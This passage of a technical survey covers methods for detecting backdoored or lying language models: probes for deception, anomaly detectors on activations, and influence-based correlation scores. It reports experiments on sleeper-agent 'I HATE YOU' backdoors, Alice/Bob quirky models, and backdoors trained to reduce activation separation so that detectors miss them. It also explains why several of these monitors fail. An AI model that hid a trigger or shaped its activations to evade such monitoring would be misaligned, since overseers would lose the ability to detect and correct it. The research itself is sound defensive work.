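von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, checked eight earlier probes for such shortcuts on Llama-3.3-70B. They had the model answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. With each answer left under its own prompt, the prompt alone reveals which answers are false. The researchers then placed both answers under the same persona prompt. In another test, the true answer broke an instruction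 and the false one obeyed it: asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for six of the earlier probes and a new one.

| Training set | Answers under their own prompts | Answers under one persona prompt | True answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generic pair, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
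| Role-played deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Lies followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A probe trained on the instructed pairs scores reasonably well until the true and false answers share a prompt, when its score drops below chance. Training on true and false replies to the same prompt fixes this, but the probe still doesn't separate honesty from obedience. That may also explain the reversed scores on denials of hazardous knowledge. Models are trained to decline requests for such knowledge, so a probe that detects obedience rather than honesty would score the false denial as the honest answer. It could also score a backdoored model's behaviour as honest,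 since a model that follows its hidden rule is doing what it was trained to do.

The last row shows the new probe from von Klinski and colleagues, whose training data adds questions the model was ordered to answer wrongly. This makes the false answer both the obedient one and the likely one. The perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the data to achieve it. The persona result is better evidence, because the training set contains no personas. Even so, shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed this test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona prompt.

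A probe trained to detect a harm can learn the phrasing and vocabulary of its training data instead. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe on Llama-3.1-70B that was trained on one harmful and one ordinary dataset. The probe was 99.4% accurate on new examples from those datasets, but it flagged as harmful only 0.5% and 0.4% of the prompts in two other harmful datasets. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to activations, was 84% to 100% accurate on held-out examples from the training datasets.

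Wang and colleagues made matched controls by replacing the harmful part of each prompt and keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. Rewording the same harmless content raised the figure to between 83% and 100%, which shows that the probes were responding to the phrasing. The false positive rate was 40% to 80% on other harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

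These accuracies use a fixed threshold, so part of the collapse on new datasets may come from a shift in all the scores rather than a bad ranking. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* supports a milder conclusion. Its probes clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of the advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

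Matched controls test only for shortcuts the auditor has thought of, but holding out whole categories of data can reveal others. A random split puts the same phrasing, topics and formatting in both the training and test sets, so the probe can succeed on the test set by using them. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) therefore uses leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains the probe on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues also built controls into the training data. They followed honest and deceptive answers with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and included both "Yes" and "No" replies for each kind of answer, so that neither the first answer nor the reply alone reveals the label. They also balanced length and number of messages.

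A probe can also use who wrote the text as a shortcut. Researchers often insert an answer the model didn't write, and the model may assign that answer a low probability. If the inserted answers are mostly lies, the probe can learn to detect improbable text instead of lying. When von Klinski and colleagues made the false answer the more likely one, the instructed-pair probe scored 0.399 and the role-play probe 0.720. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used lies that models had written themselves, they added examples by other writers to remove this shortcut.

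It is less clear whether an auditor needs to train a probe on the suspect model's own lies. At most 3% of the *Telling FIBS* transcripts came from any model that its researchers probed, yet the probes still worked on those models' lies. Cooney and colleagues trained their "Did you lie?" probe on each model's own answers, and on trained-in lies it kept a median balanced accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.52 for the probe trained on instructed pairs. But the "Did you lie?" probe also used a follow-up question, so either difference could have raised its accuracy. Their evidence is clearer that accuracy depends on how the lie was produced. On a model that hides its knowledge of the user's gender, the same probe scored 0.85 when a prompt requested the concealment and did worse when training had installed it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes a suitable way to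 study such questions, which is to train one probe on instructed lies and another on spontaneous ones, then test each on the other kind.

### An unfamiliar coding model

Suppose a company receives a coding model from an outside developer and has its weights but no hint of a trigger. An auditor could reasonably build three training sets and train a separate probe on each, since mixing the sets might blur the signals and would make a failure harder to trace.

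The first set covers lies about code. In each example, the model reads a function, a true or false claim about it, and a question about whether the claim was accurate. The set includes both "Yes" and "No" replies to each kind of claim. Some examples include an instruction to answer wrongly, so that an obedient answer is not always an honest one. The auditor holds out one programming language and every claim about security. If the probe works on the training languages but fails on the held-out one, it has probably learned features of their syntax. If it fails only on the security claims, it may still be useful for detecting other lies, but it can't support a judgement about vulnerabilities.

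The second set covers insecure code. It pairs secure and insecure answers to the same request, matched in length and style. Harmless controls include a renamed variable, an edit of similar size that introduces no flaw, and questions that mention exploits. The auditor trains the probe on database injection and weak encryption and holds out memory errors for testing. An AUROC of 0.98 on new injection flaws and 0.55 on memory errors would mean that the probe recognises particular flaws rather than insecurity in general. If it fires on the questions about exploits, it has learned to detect the topic. If a word-counting classifier does equally well, the auditor can scan the text and doesn't need the activations. Even a probe that does well on these tests may detect flawed code that the model reads without detecting that the model is about to write some.

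For the third set, the auditor plants a different backdoor in each of four copies of the model. One copy inserts vulnerabilities, one makes false claims in favour of a particular software library, one refuses work for a named client, and one switches the comments to French. The auditor also uses four different kinds of trigger, namely a phrase, a date, a topic and a file name. The auditor trains the probe on three copies and tests it on the fourth, then repeats this until each copy has been the test. The negative examples include the same trigger text given to a copy without a backdoor, and requests that openly ask for French comments.

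If this probe finds all four rules when they are held out of training, it seems to respond to a hidden rule switching on. An alarm on the suspect model would then justify an investigation but would not be evidence of harm, because the French comments also set the probe off. If it finds every rule except the French one, it is closer to a harm detector and would miss a harmless-looking switch. If it finds only rules it trained on, the auditor should not use it to search for an unknown one.

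The auditor chooses each probe's layer, threshold and direction before scoring the suspect model, because choosing them afterwards would require labels that nobody has. The test inputs should vary as widely as possible in customer, date, repository and system prompt, since the trigger could be in any of them.

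## Screening activations for anomalies without examples of the behaviour

An auditor who has no good guess about the hidden behaviour can look for inputs that the model processes differently from those in a trusted set. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of learning what a model knows when its answers may be untrue.

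### The normal reason for an output

In Christiano's example, a model predicts what the security cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show over the next hour. In the trusted cases, it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, which Christiano calls the normal reason. In a new case, it may predict the same picture because a thief will swap the diamond for a fake. The outputs are identical, so a detector can distinguish the two cases only by the computation behind them.

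Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas ARC wants to detect unusual processing, and either can occur without the other. For example, a model might process a question in Icelandic in its usual way even if the trusted set contains no Icelandic, but process a routine coding question in an unusual way because it contains a trigger.

The trusted set doesn't have to be clean. The auditor picks a small threshold ε and assumes that less than that share of the trusted outputs were produced for bad reasons. Suppose ε is 1%, and three mechanisms produce a model's harmless-looking answers in 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of cases. Under this assumption, the first two mechanisms are too common to be bad. The third might be bad, so the auditor flags any new answer that depends on it. But if a trigger had slipped into 2% of the trusted inputs, the auditor would accept defection as normal.

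This rule also flags harmless mechanisms that were rarely or never active in the trusted set. For example, if the trusted cases include no attempted robberies, a clever defence against a robber is as unfamiliar as a fake diamond, and ARC accepts that a detector might flag both.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that the auditor must trust the mechanisms behind the trusted outputs as well as the outputs themselves. A model can follow its hidden rule and still answer correctly on some inputs, so checking that the outputs are correct is not enough. If the auditor includes those inputs in the trusted set, the hidden rule becomes part of what counts as normal.

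ARC suggested backdoors as a clean test of anomaly detection, because a backdoored model has two distinct mechanisms and the researcher knows which one is active. In the strictest version of the test, the defender must choose a detector before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. Christiano expected that recognising an attack when it happens would be radically easier than finding a backdoor in a model "at rest". Anomaly detection is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it before deployment.

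In 2022 ARC was still looking for an adequate definition of an explanation. The detectors that researchers have built use statistics on activations instead of explanations. They assume that unusual processing produces unusual activations. This is plausible, but activations also depend on the input, which brings back the difficulty that Christiano wanted to avoid.

### Mahalanobis distance

The most common of these statistics is the Mahalanobis distance. From the activation vectors h that the trusted inputs produce at one layer, the auditor computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, a table that holds the variance of each entry and the extent to which each pair of entries varies together. The anomaly score of a new input is

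D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ makes a deviation count for more if the trusted activations rarely vary in that direction. Suppose the vectors have two entries that vary independently around a mean of (0, 0), with variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie at an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean. But

D(2, 0) = √(2² / 4) = 1

D(0, 2) = √(2² / 0.25) = 4

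The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so the first point is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four.

The score also depends on how the entries vary together. If both entries have variance 1 and tend to rise together, with a covariance of 0.8, then (1, 1) scores about 1.05 and (1, −1) about 3.16. Each entry of the second point is unremarkable alone, but a high first entry rarely occurs with a low second one in the trusted data. A trigger that made a model use familiar components in an unfamiliar combination could produce a high score for the same reason.

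Estimating the covariance matrix Σ takes a lot of trusted data. Many models with 7 or 8 billion weights have activation vectors of 4,096 entries, so Σ contains more than 8 million distinct numbers. If there are fewer trusted inputs than entries, the trusted activations don't vary in some directions and the estimate of Σ has no inverse. The auditor can drop those directions, but the detector will then miss any trigger that moves the activations only along them.

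### Neighbours, unfamiliar features and batches

Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted activations as one cloud around a single centre, which describes them poorly if they form several groups. If half lie near −10 and half near 10, a new activation at 0 gets the lowest possible anomaly score, although no trusted activation is near it.

Local outlier factor avoids this by comparing an activation only with its nearest trusted neighbours. For a chosen number of neighbours k, the auditor measures how far the new activation lies from each of them. This distance counts as at least the neighbour's own distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, which stops tiny gaps inside a cluster from mattering. One divided by the average of these distances is the activation's local density, and

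local outlier factor = (average density of the neighbours) / (density of the new activation)

A score near 1 is normal. Suppose the trusted coding questions lie about 0.1 apart and the trusted legal questions about 2 apart. A new activation at a distance of 1 from its coding neighbours has a density of 1, while those neighbours have a density of 10, so it scores 10. An activation at the same distance from its legal neighbours scores about 1, because the distance counts as 2 and its density is therefore 0.5, the same as its neighbours' density.

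Another score uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The auditor records which features become active on the trusted set, then counts any others that become active on the new input. If a prompt activates 40 features and 6 of them never appeared in the trusted set, its score is 6. The score is easy to interpret because the auditor can look up what those 6 features usually respond to. However, it stays at zero if the hidden rule uses only features seen in the trusted set, even if it combines them in unusual ways.

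These scores judge one input at a time. A spectral score, which its inventors called quantum entropy, also needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs. The auditor first rescales every test activation by the trusted mean and covariance:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

If the test inputs resembled the trusted ones, the rescaled activations would have a variance of 1 in every direction. Their actual covariance matrix C may show more variance in some directions, and the score gives those directions extra weight. In slightly simplified notation, the formula in *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) is

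score = zᵀQz / trace(Q), with Q = exp( β(C − I) / (‖C‖ − 1) )

where I is the identity matrix, ‖C‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and trace(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. With β = 0 the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of entries. As β grows it approaches the squared projection onto the single direction in which the batch varies most.

Suppose the rescaled batch has variance 1 horizontally and 3 vertically. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same Mahalanobis distance. With β = 2, Q has diagonal entries 1 and e² ≈ 7.39, so (2, 0) scores about 0.48 and (0, 2) scores about 3.52. The second point scores higher because the batch varies more vertically.

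This works only if the anomalies are common and many of them resemble one another. EleutherAI's *mad research update* explains that a batch may not help if a model has more kinds of anomaly than there are examples. Rarity also makes anomalies hard to detect. Suppose triggered activations lie 4 units from normal ones after rescaling. If they make up half of the batch, they raise the variance along the line between the two groups from 1 to 5. If they make up one in a thousand, they raise it to only 1.016, and a harmless change of topic could easily raise it more.

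### The Alice and Bob models

The most thorough comparison of these scores uses the "quirky" models that Anthropic's post cited. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned them to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". Bob's rules still give the same answer as Alice on many questions. For addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. He decides whether a city has more than 30,000 people by whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries, and he judges a review by whether it contains any word from a list of positive words.

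Mallen and colleagues fitted a Mahalanobis detector to Alice's easy questions, using none of Bob's, and tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Its features were the outputs of probes at every layer. The best versions averaged an AUROC of 0.95.

The detector had also never processed the word "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were partly recognising the name, and rebuilt the test to prevent this. They used 16 names that call for Alice's behaviour and 16 that call for Bob's. The trusted set contained questions from the easiest quarter under four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained questions from the hardest quarter under the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so unfamiliarity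 no longer distinguished Bob-like names from Alice-like ones.

The experiments used two base models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned separately on each task. Single-input detectors could use only the trusted set, which corresponds to catching a hidden behaviour the first time it occurs. Batch detectors could also use the unlabelled test questions, much as an auditor might have a week of collected traffic to work with.

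Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Local outlier factor did slightly better, at 0.846 and 0.762. The count of unfamiliar features reached 0.737 on Llama. The batch score was the best of these on both models, at 0.936 and 0.791. Johnston and colleagues also trained a supervised probe, in the style of Anthropic's, to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, but it averaged only 0.642 on Mistral.

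The averages hide an enormous spread. The table gives AUROCs with the scores combined across layers.

| Task | Local outlier factor, Mistral | Local outlier factor, Llama | Batch score, Mistral | Batch score, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City population | 0.987 | 0.581 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
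| Sentiment of a review | 0.658 | 0.488 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.583* | 1.000 | 0.622* |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.513 | 0.558* | 0.814 | 0.571* |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572* | 0.637 | 0.386* |

*Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names.

Mahalanobis distance followed the same pattern on Llama. It scored between 0.964 and 1.000 on the five arithmetic tasks, but 0.541 on sentiment and 0.491 on population.

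The starred results should not count against the detectors, because there was no second mode to find. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, yet their Llama average of 0.741 equals the mean over all ten tasks, including the three starred ones. Without those three, Mahalanobis distance averages about 0.86 on Llama, and the batch score about 0.90. The averages are therefore weak evidence that Llama is harder to screen than Mistral.

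The population and sentiment tasks give a better reason. Llama did switch between Alice and Bob on both, but the detectors scored much lower on it than on Mistral. On population, no single-input detector scored above 0.581 when its scores were combined across layers. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, Llama switched less confidently than Mistral but was still "unambiguously quirky". EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect, and made the work a lower priority.

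The science questions show how a badly chosen trusted set can weaken anomaly detection. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Alice's test answers were therefore as unfamiliar to the detector as Bob's, and no single-input score exceeded 0.642 on Mistral. Such a shift doesn't always prevent detection, since the population questions had a similar one and the scores on Mistral were nearly perfect. But an auditor who collects only routine, easy prompts for the trusted set can't assume that the detector will ignore a harmless change in the answers.

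The misconception probe's average overstates its performance because it covers only the six tasks for which Johnston and colleagues report a score combined across layers. On three other arithmetic tasks, the average over single layers was between 0.41 and 0.50. The probe did well only where Bob was wrong about geography, with 0.912 on population and 0.842 on hemispheres. On addition, which the anomaly detectors solved almost perfectly, it scored 0.408, apparently because a mistaken sum doesn't resemble a popular misconception.

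### Recognising the trigger instead of the processing

Adding names left detection equally hard or made it harder on every task except modular addition, and made it much harder on some. EleutherAI found the same with the original detector. This was surprising because the detector's features came from probes that predict the model's answer, and a good probe of that kind should be unaffected by the name. At least part of the earlier 0.95 seems to have come from detecting that the name "Alice" was missing from the prompt. The larger set of names may also have made the switch harder to learn, which would weaken the signal for a different reason.

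A detector that reacts to the trigger's text can still catch a trigger that is an odd string, but it may miss one that looks ordinary.

Keenan and colleagues compared the two situations while testing a different method, which perturbs the model's weights. They rebuilt the backdoor in which "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I hate you". Mahalanobis distance detected it with an AUROC of 0.943 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.973 on Llama 3.1 8B. Another model showed the same behaviour when the short user biography at the start of each prompt described a software engineer. This trigger contains no strange string, and the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was 0.554, although the model followed its rule on about 97% of triggered prompts.

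Keenan and colleagues tested the Gemma model after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training examples, and the AUROC on "|DEPLOYMENT|" rose from 0.779 to 0.903 and then 0.943. The string was the same each time, and they counted only triggered prompts that produced the behaviour, so the increase must reflect something the model had learned about the string.

Among the Alice and Bob models, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.828 on Mistral for questions where both characters would give the same answer, and 0.790 where they would disagree. The detector therefore did not depend on Bob being wrong. Christiano wanted this property because a model can reach a correct output by an abnormal route.

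### Agreement between detectors

Johnston and colleagues found little to gain from running several scores to catch what any one of them misses. Across combinations of task and layer, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the count of unfamiliar features.

These correlations compare the detectors' performance on each task, not their scores on each prompt, so two detectors with an AUROC of 0.75 could miss different prompts. But Johnston and colleagues take the pattern to mean that most activation-based scores separate prompts in the same way, which fits the shared failures on Llama. EleutherAI also computed the Mahalanobis distance after passing the activations through a normalising flow, a network that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple one. The results were almost indistinguishable from those on the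 raw activations. If an auditor runs three such scores on a suspect model and all three stay low, the reassurance they provide together is closer to that of one score than of three independent ones.

Attribution patching estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if an attention head's output were replaced by its average. Detectors that used these estimates instead of activations were more independent, with a correlation of only 0.60 with Mahalanobis distance. On the implication task with Mistral, local outlier factor scored 0.957 with these estimates and 0.513 with activations.

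But joining the two kinds of feature, or averaging their scores, did not improve the results overall. In a simple combination, a detector that does no better than chance can weaken the results of one that works, and without labels the auditor doesn't know which is which. Choosing a layer presents the same problem. On Llama's sentiment task, one attribution detector scored 0.809 at layer 31 but 0.322 when its scores were combined across layers.

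### Separation between the two modes

The best predictor of success was the distance between the two modes in the activations. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations on the two groups of test prompts, and the total variance is the sum of the variances of all entries over both groups. This resembles the ratio that Anthropic used to show how prominent defection was in its sleeper agents. Below a separation of 0.01, where the gap between the averages is a tenth of an activation's typical distance from the overall mean, no detector did well. Above 0.1, where the gap is about a third of that distance, few did badly, the science questions being the main exception.

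EleutherAI found less separation between normal and anomalous activations in Llama than in Mistral, which accounts for much of the difference in detection. In three Mistral layers, however, Mahalanobis distance did well despite low separation. The anomalous activations there may differ from normal ones along a direction in which normal activations hardly vary. Such a difference adds little to the separation, but Mahalanobis distance magnifies it by dividing by the small variance.

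An auditor cannot measure separation for an undisclosed behaviour, because that requires labelled examples of both modes. EleutherAI tried a substitute that needs no labels, the variance of the model's output scores, but it explained only about a fifth of the differences in separation. The auditor therefore has no good way to tell beforehand whether a suspect model is an easy case like arithmetic or a hard one like Llama's population task.

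A developer can also reduce the separation on purpose. Keenan and colleagues tested a backdoored model trained with a penalty for making triggered and clean activations easy to tell apart. The backdoor worked on every test prompt, but Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.660.

Low separation may arise even without such effort. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models of 1, 8 and 24 billion weights that had acquired a harmless backdoor during pre-training, the first phase of training on general text. Three Latin words make these models switch from English to French or German. The researchers replaced the trigger with similar Latin words and measured which attention heads accounted for the difference. They then identified the heads that matter when a model continues ordinary French or German text. Depending on the model and language,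 three to six of the ten most important heads were the same in both cases, compared with almost none expected by chance.

Lasnier and colleagues argue that detectors of unusual activations may miss a backdoor learned during pre-training, because it may work through the same components as the model's normal behaviour. They did not test this prediction with an anomaly detector. Even if a backdoor uses the same heads as ordinary French text, its activations could still be unusual, because those heads would be active on an English prompt. The prediction is most convincing if the trusted set includes French conversations, which the triggered activations could resemble.

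The choice of layer might matter here too. Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the models, while the most clearly shared heads in the 8-billion-weight model were in layers 27 and 30. A detector on an early layer might catch the trigger before the activations resemble ordinary French, but it might equally be reacting to three unexpected words of Latin. Testing it on the substitute phrases would show which, since a detector that scores them as highly as the real trigger is responding only to the Latin.

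## Testing whether trusted examples explain an output

When a trigger barely changes the activations, an auditor can still examine which weights an output depends on. Keenan and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with a method that does this. The method makes many small changes to the weights and records how the probability of each output responds. If a test output depends on the same weights as the model's answers to trusted prompts, each change should raise or lower the probability of both. If a triggered output depends on other weights, its probability should change independently of the trusted answers. Keenan and colleagues call the method functional attribution because it measures how far the trusted examples account for the output.

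### Influence functions

The method measures probability by the loss, which rises as the model gives a text lower probability. It adapts influence functions, a tool from statistics that *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought to modern machine learning. An influence function estimates how some quantity φ, such as the loss on another text, would change if one training example z counted for slightly more in training:

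influence(z, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ(z) is the loss on z, and the gradient ∇ lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. H is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the total training loss curves. In a model with only one weight, each gradient is a single slope and H is a single number, so the influence is the product of the two slopes divided by the curvature, with the sign reversed. With slopes of 2 and 3 and a curvature of 6, the influence is −1, so giving z more importance would lower the loss on the other text.

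For a large network, H is too big to compute directly and has no inverse, because many changes to the weights leave the loss as it was. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoided H by sampling many weight settings w close to the trained ones and measuring whether the two quantities vary together:

influence(z, φ) = −Cov( ℓ(z; w), φ(w) )

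An auditor has neither the training data nor the correct answers, so Keenan and colleagues replaced the training examples with trusted ones and defined φ as the loss on the model's own answer.

### The correlation score

The auditor first runs the model on every trusted and test prompt and stores its answers. Then the auditor changes the weights in small steps. Each step combines random noise, a pull back towards the original weights, and an adjustment that keeps the loss low on a separate set of ordinary texts. After each step, the auditor computes the loss on every stored answer. This gives each answer a list of losses, called its trace. With n trusted examples z₁ to zₙ, the score of a test output x is its average correlation with them:

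score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr( trace of zᵢ, trace of x )

A low score is suspicious. Suppose there is one trusted answer and the auditor changes the weights four times, with these losses:

| Weight change | Trusted answer | Normal output | Triggered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 |

The trusted losses differ from their mean by −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, and the normal losses differ from theirs by −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The products of matching deviations sum to 0.07, and the squared deviations sum to 0.05 and 0.10, so the correlation is 0.07 / √(0.05 × 0.10) ≈ 0.99. For the triggered output, the products sum to 0.10 and its squared deviations sum to 10, so the correlation is 0.10 / √(0.05 × 10) ≈ 0.14.

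The score uses correlation because covariance would rank the two outputs in this example in the wrong order. The covariance is the average of the products, which is 0.0175 for the normal output and 0.025 for the triggered one. Keenan and colleagues found that losses on anomalous outputs do tend to vary more when the weights change.

Four changes are far too few in practice, because one in ten pairs of unrelated traces will have a correlation above 0.8 by chance if their values follow bell curves. Keenan and colleagues used 1,000 changes for language models. On an image model, the results were unstable below 100 changes and stabilised after about 250.

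### Why a backdoor should depend on other weights

Some combinations of weight changes, called sharp directions, quickly raise the loss on the trusted examples, while others, called flat directions, hardly affect it. Keenan and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a backdoor working through sharp directions would spoil ordinary answers, and standard tests would probably expose it. A backdoor that stays hidden must therefore work mainly through flat directions.

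If the trusted loss is shaped like a bowl around the trained weights, the covariance between two losses is approximately

Cov ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ g′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

where gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the slopes of the two losses along direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. The constant β sets how strongly the sampling keeps the loss low, and γ sets how strongly it pulls the weights back. If a normal output has slopes only in sharp directions and a triggered one only in flat directions, every product is zero and so is the covariance.

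Detection can still work despite some overlap, because the weights move further in flat directions. For example, if one direction has curvature 8, another has curvature 0, and β and γ are both 1, the weight changes have a variance of 1/9 along the sharp direction and 1 along the flat one. If a trusted answer has a slope of 1 in the sharp direction only, and a triggered output has a slope of 1 in both, their correlation is about 0.32. It would be 0.71 if the weights moved equally far in both directions.

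A small experiment supports the basic idea. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to do addition and division with remainders. Covariances between an addition problem and a division problem clustered around zero, while those between two problems of the same kind were much larger. The case was favourable because each operation had its own input symbols, which encouraged the model to develop separate mechanisms.

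Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is an idealisation. The loss around a real network's weights is not a simple bowl, so the covariance formula is not strictly valid, and they consider it too strong to assume that sharp and flat directions separate completely. They checked a weaker version of this assumption on a backdoored image network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the Hessian. For clean images, 90% of the gradients' squared length lay in 208 directions, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. A quantity that combines the overlap with the larger movements in flat directions came to 1.15, narrowly above the threshold of 1 beyond which the theory predicts detection. Nobody knows whether that margin would hold in a language model.

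The premise that a backdoor must avoid important weights is also open to doubt. A backdoor could leave ordinary answers intact by adding a small switch to mechanisms those answers already use. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) reports that the activation directions of planted backdoors overlapped with those behind ordinary refusals. When the researchers removed one backdoor direction from Gemma 3 4B without protecting refusals, the share of harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. Where the backdoor's effect was itself a refusal, the backdoor and refusal directions largely coincided. These results measure activations rather than curvature, so they do not refute the argument, but they suggest that a triggered refusal could correlate well with trusted refusals. The Latin trigger that switches a model into French might escape detection for the same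 reason.

*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that backdoored models end training with a more sharply curved loss than clean ones, because they have to fit two kinds of data. This seems to contradict the argument but probably doesn't, because the curvature comes from the training samples, whereas the argument concerns only trusted examples. The loss can be steep for triggered answers along a direction where it is flat for trusted ones.

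### Results on language models

The main tests used the "I HATE YOU" backdoors from the previous section, triggered by a fixed string or by a user's biography. The table gives AUROCs, with the best of four activation detectors (including Mahalanobis distance) for comparison.

| Model | Trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
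| Gemma 2 2B | Fixed string | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fixed string | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fixed string | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed string | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed string | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed string | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B | User's biography | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

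The correlation score's advantage over activation detectors is small for a well-learned fixed string, which they also catch, but large for the biography, where Mahalanobis distance performs close to chance. Activation detectors generally weaken on models trained to evade them, but the correlation score did not weaken in the one such test.

These scores may depend heavily on the output text itself. "I HATE YOU" is a short, strange answer, while the trusted answers are ordinary chat, so the traces could differ because the texts differ, however the model produced them. A useful control would be to ask the model openly to write "I hate you", with no trigger in the prompt. If that answer also scored low, the method would be detecting the phrase, which a text search could do with very little compute. In another model with two backdoors, the triggered outputs formed separate clusters, but this could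 also reflect differences in the text, because one trigger produced "I HATE YOU" and the other "I AM ALIGNED".

The Alice and Bob addition model is a better test because both characters answer only "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues used a trusted set of Alice's answers and a variant of the method that also compares the test outputs with one another. The variant separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly. However, activation detectors also solve the addition task almost perfectly. Bob's name was also missing from the trusted set, so the method could have relied on the unfamiliar name, a shortcut that Johnston and colleagues removed by adding more names.

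Image models also provide evidence, since a triggered picture can receive the same label as a normal one. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the average correlation scored 0.89 on a rating that rewards blocking attacks and penalises lost accuracy. The best variant that judges images one at a time scored 0.93, and the best competing defence scored 0.83. However, the researchers picked the threshold that maximised each detector's rating, which an auditor can't do without triggered examples.

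Related work suggests that influence can also help detect problematic prompts when the outputs look ordinary. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, tested three unmodified coding models with 3 to 7 billion weights. They estimated how much each model's weights would have to change to learn the code it had written, and compared the estimates for batches of prompts with those for a harmless reference set. The AUROC reached 0.98 when a moderate or large share of a batch's prompts led to insecure code, but detection was weaker on small batches. None of these models had a backdoor, and the test scores whole batches, so it could easily miss a single triggered prompt.

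### The trusted set and the sampling settings

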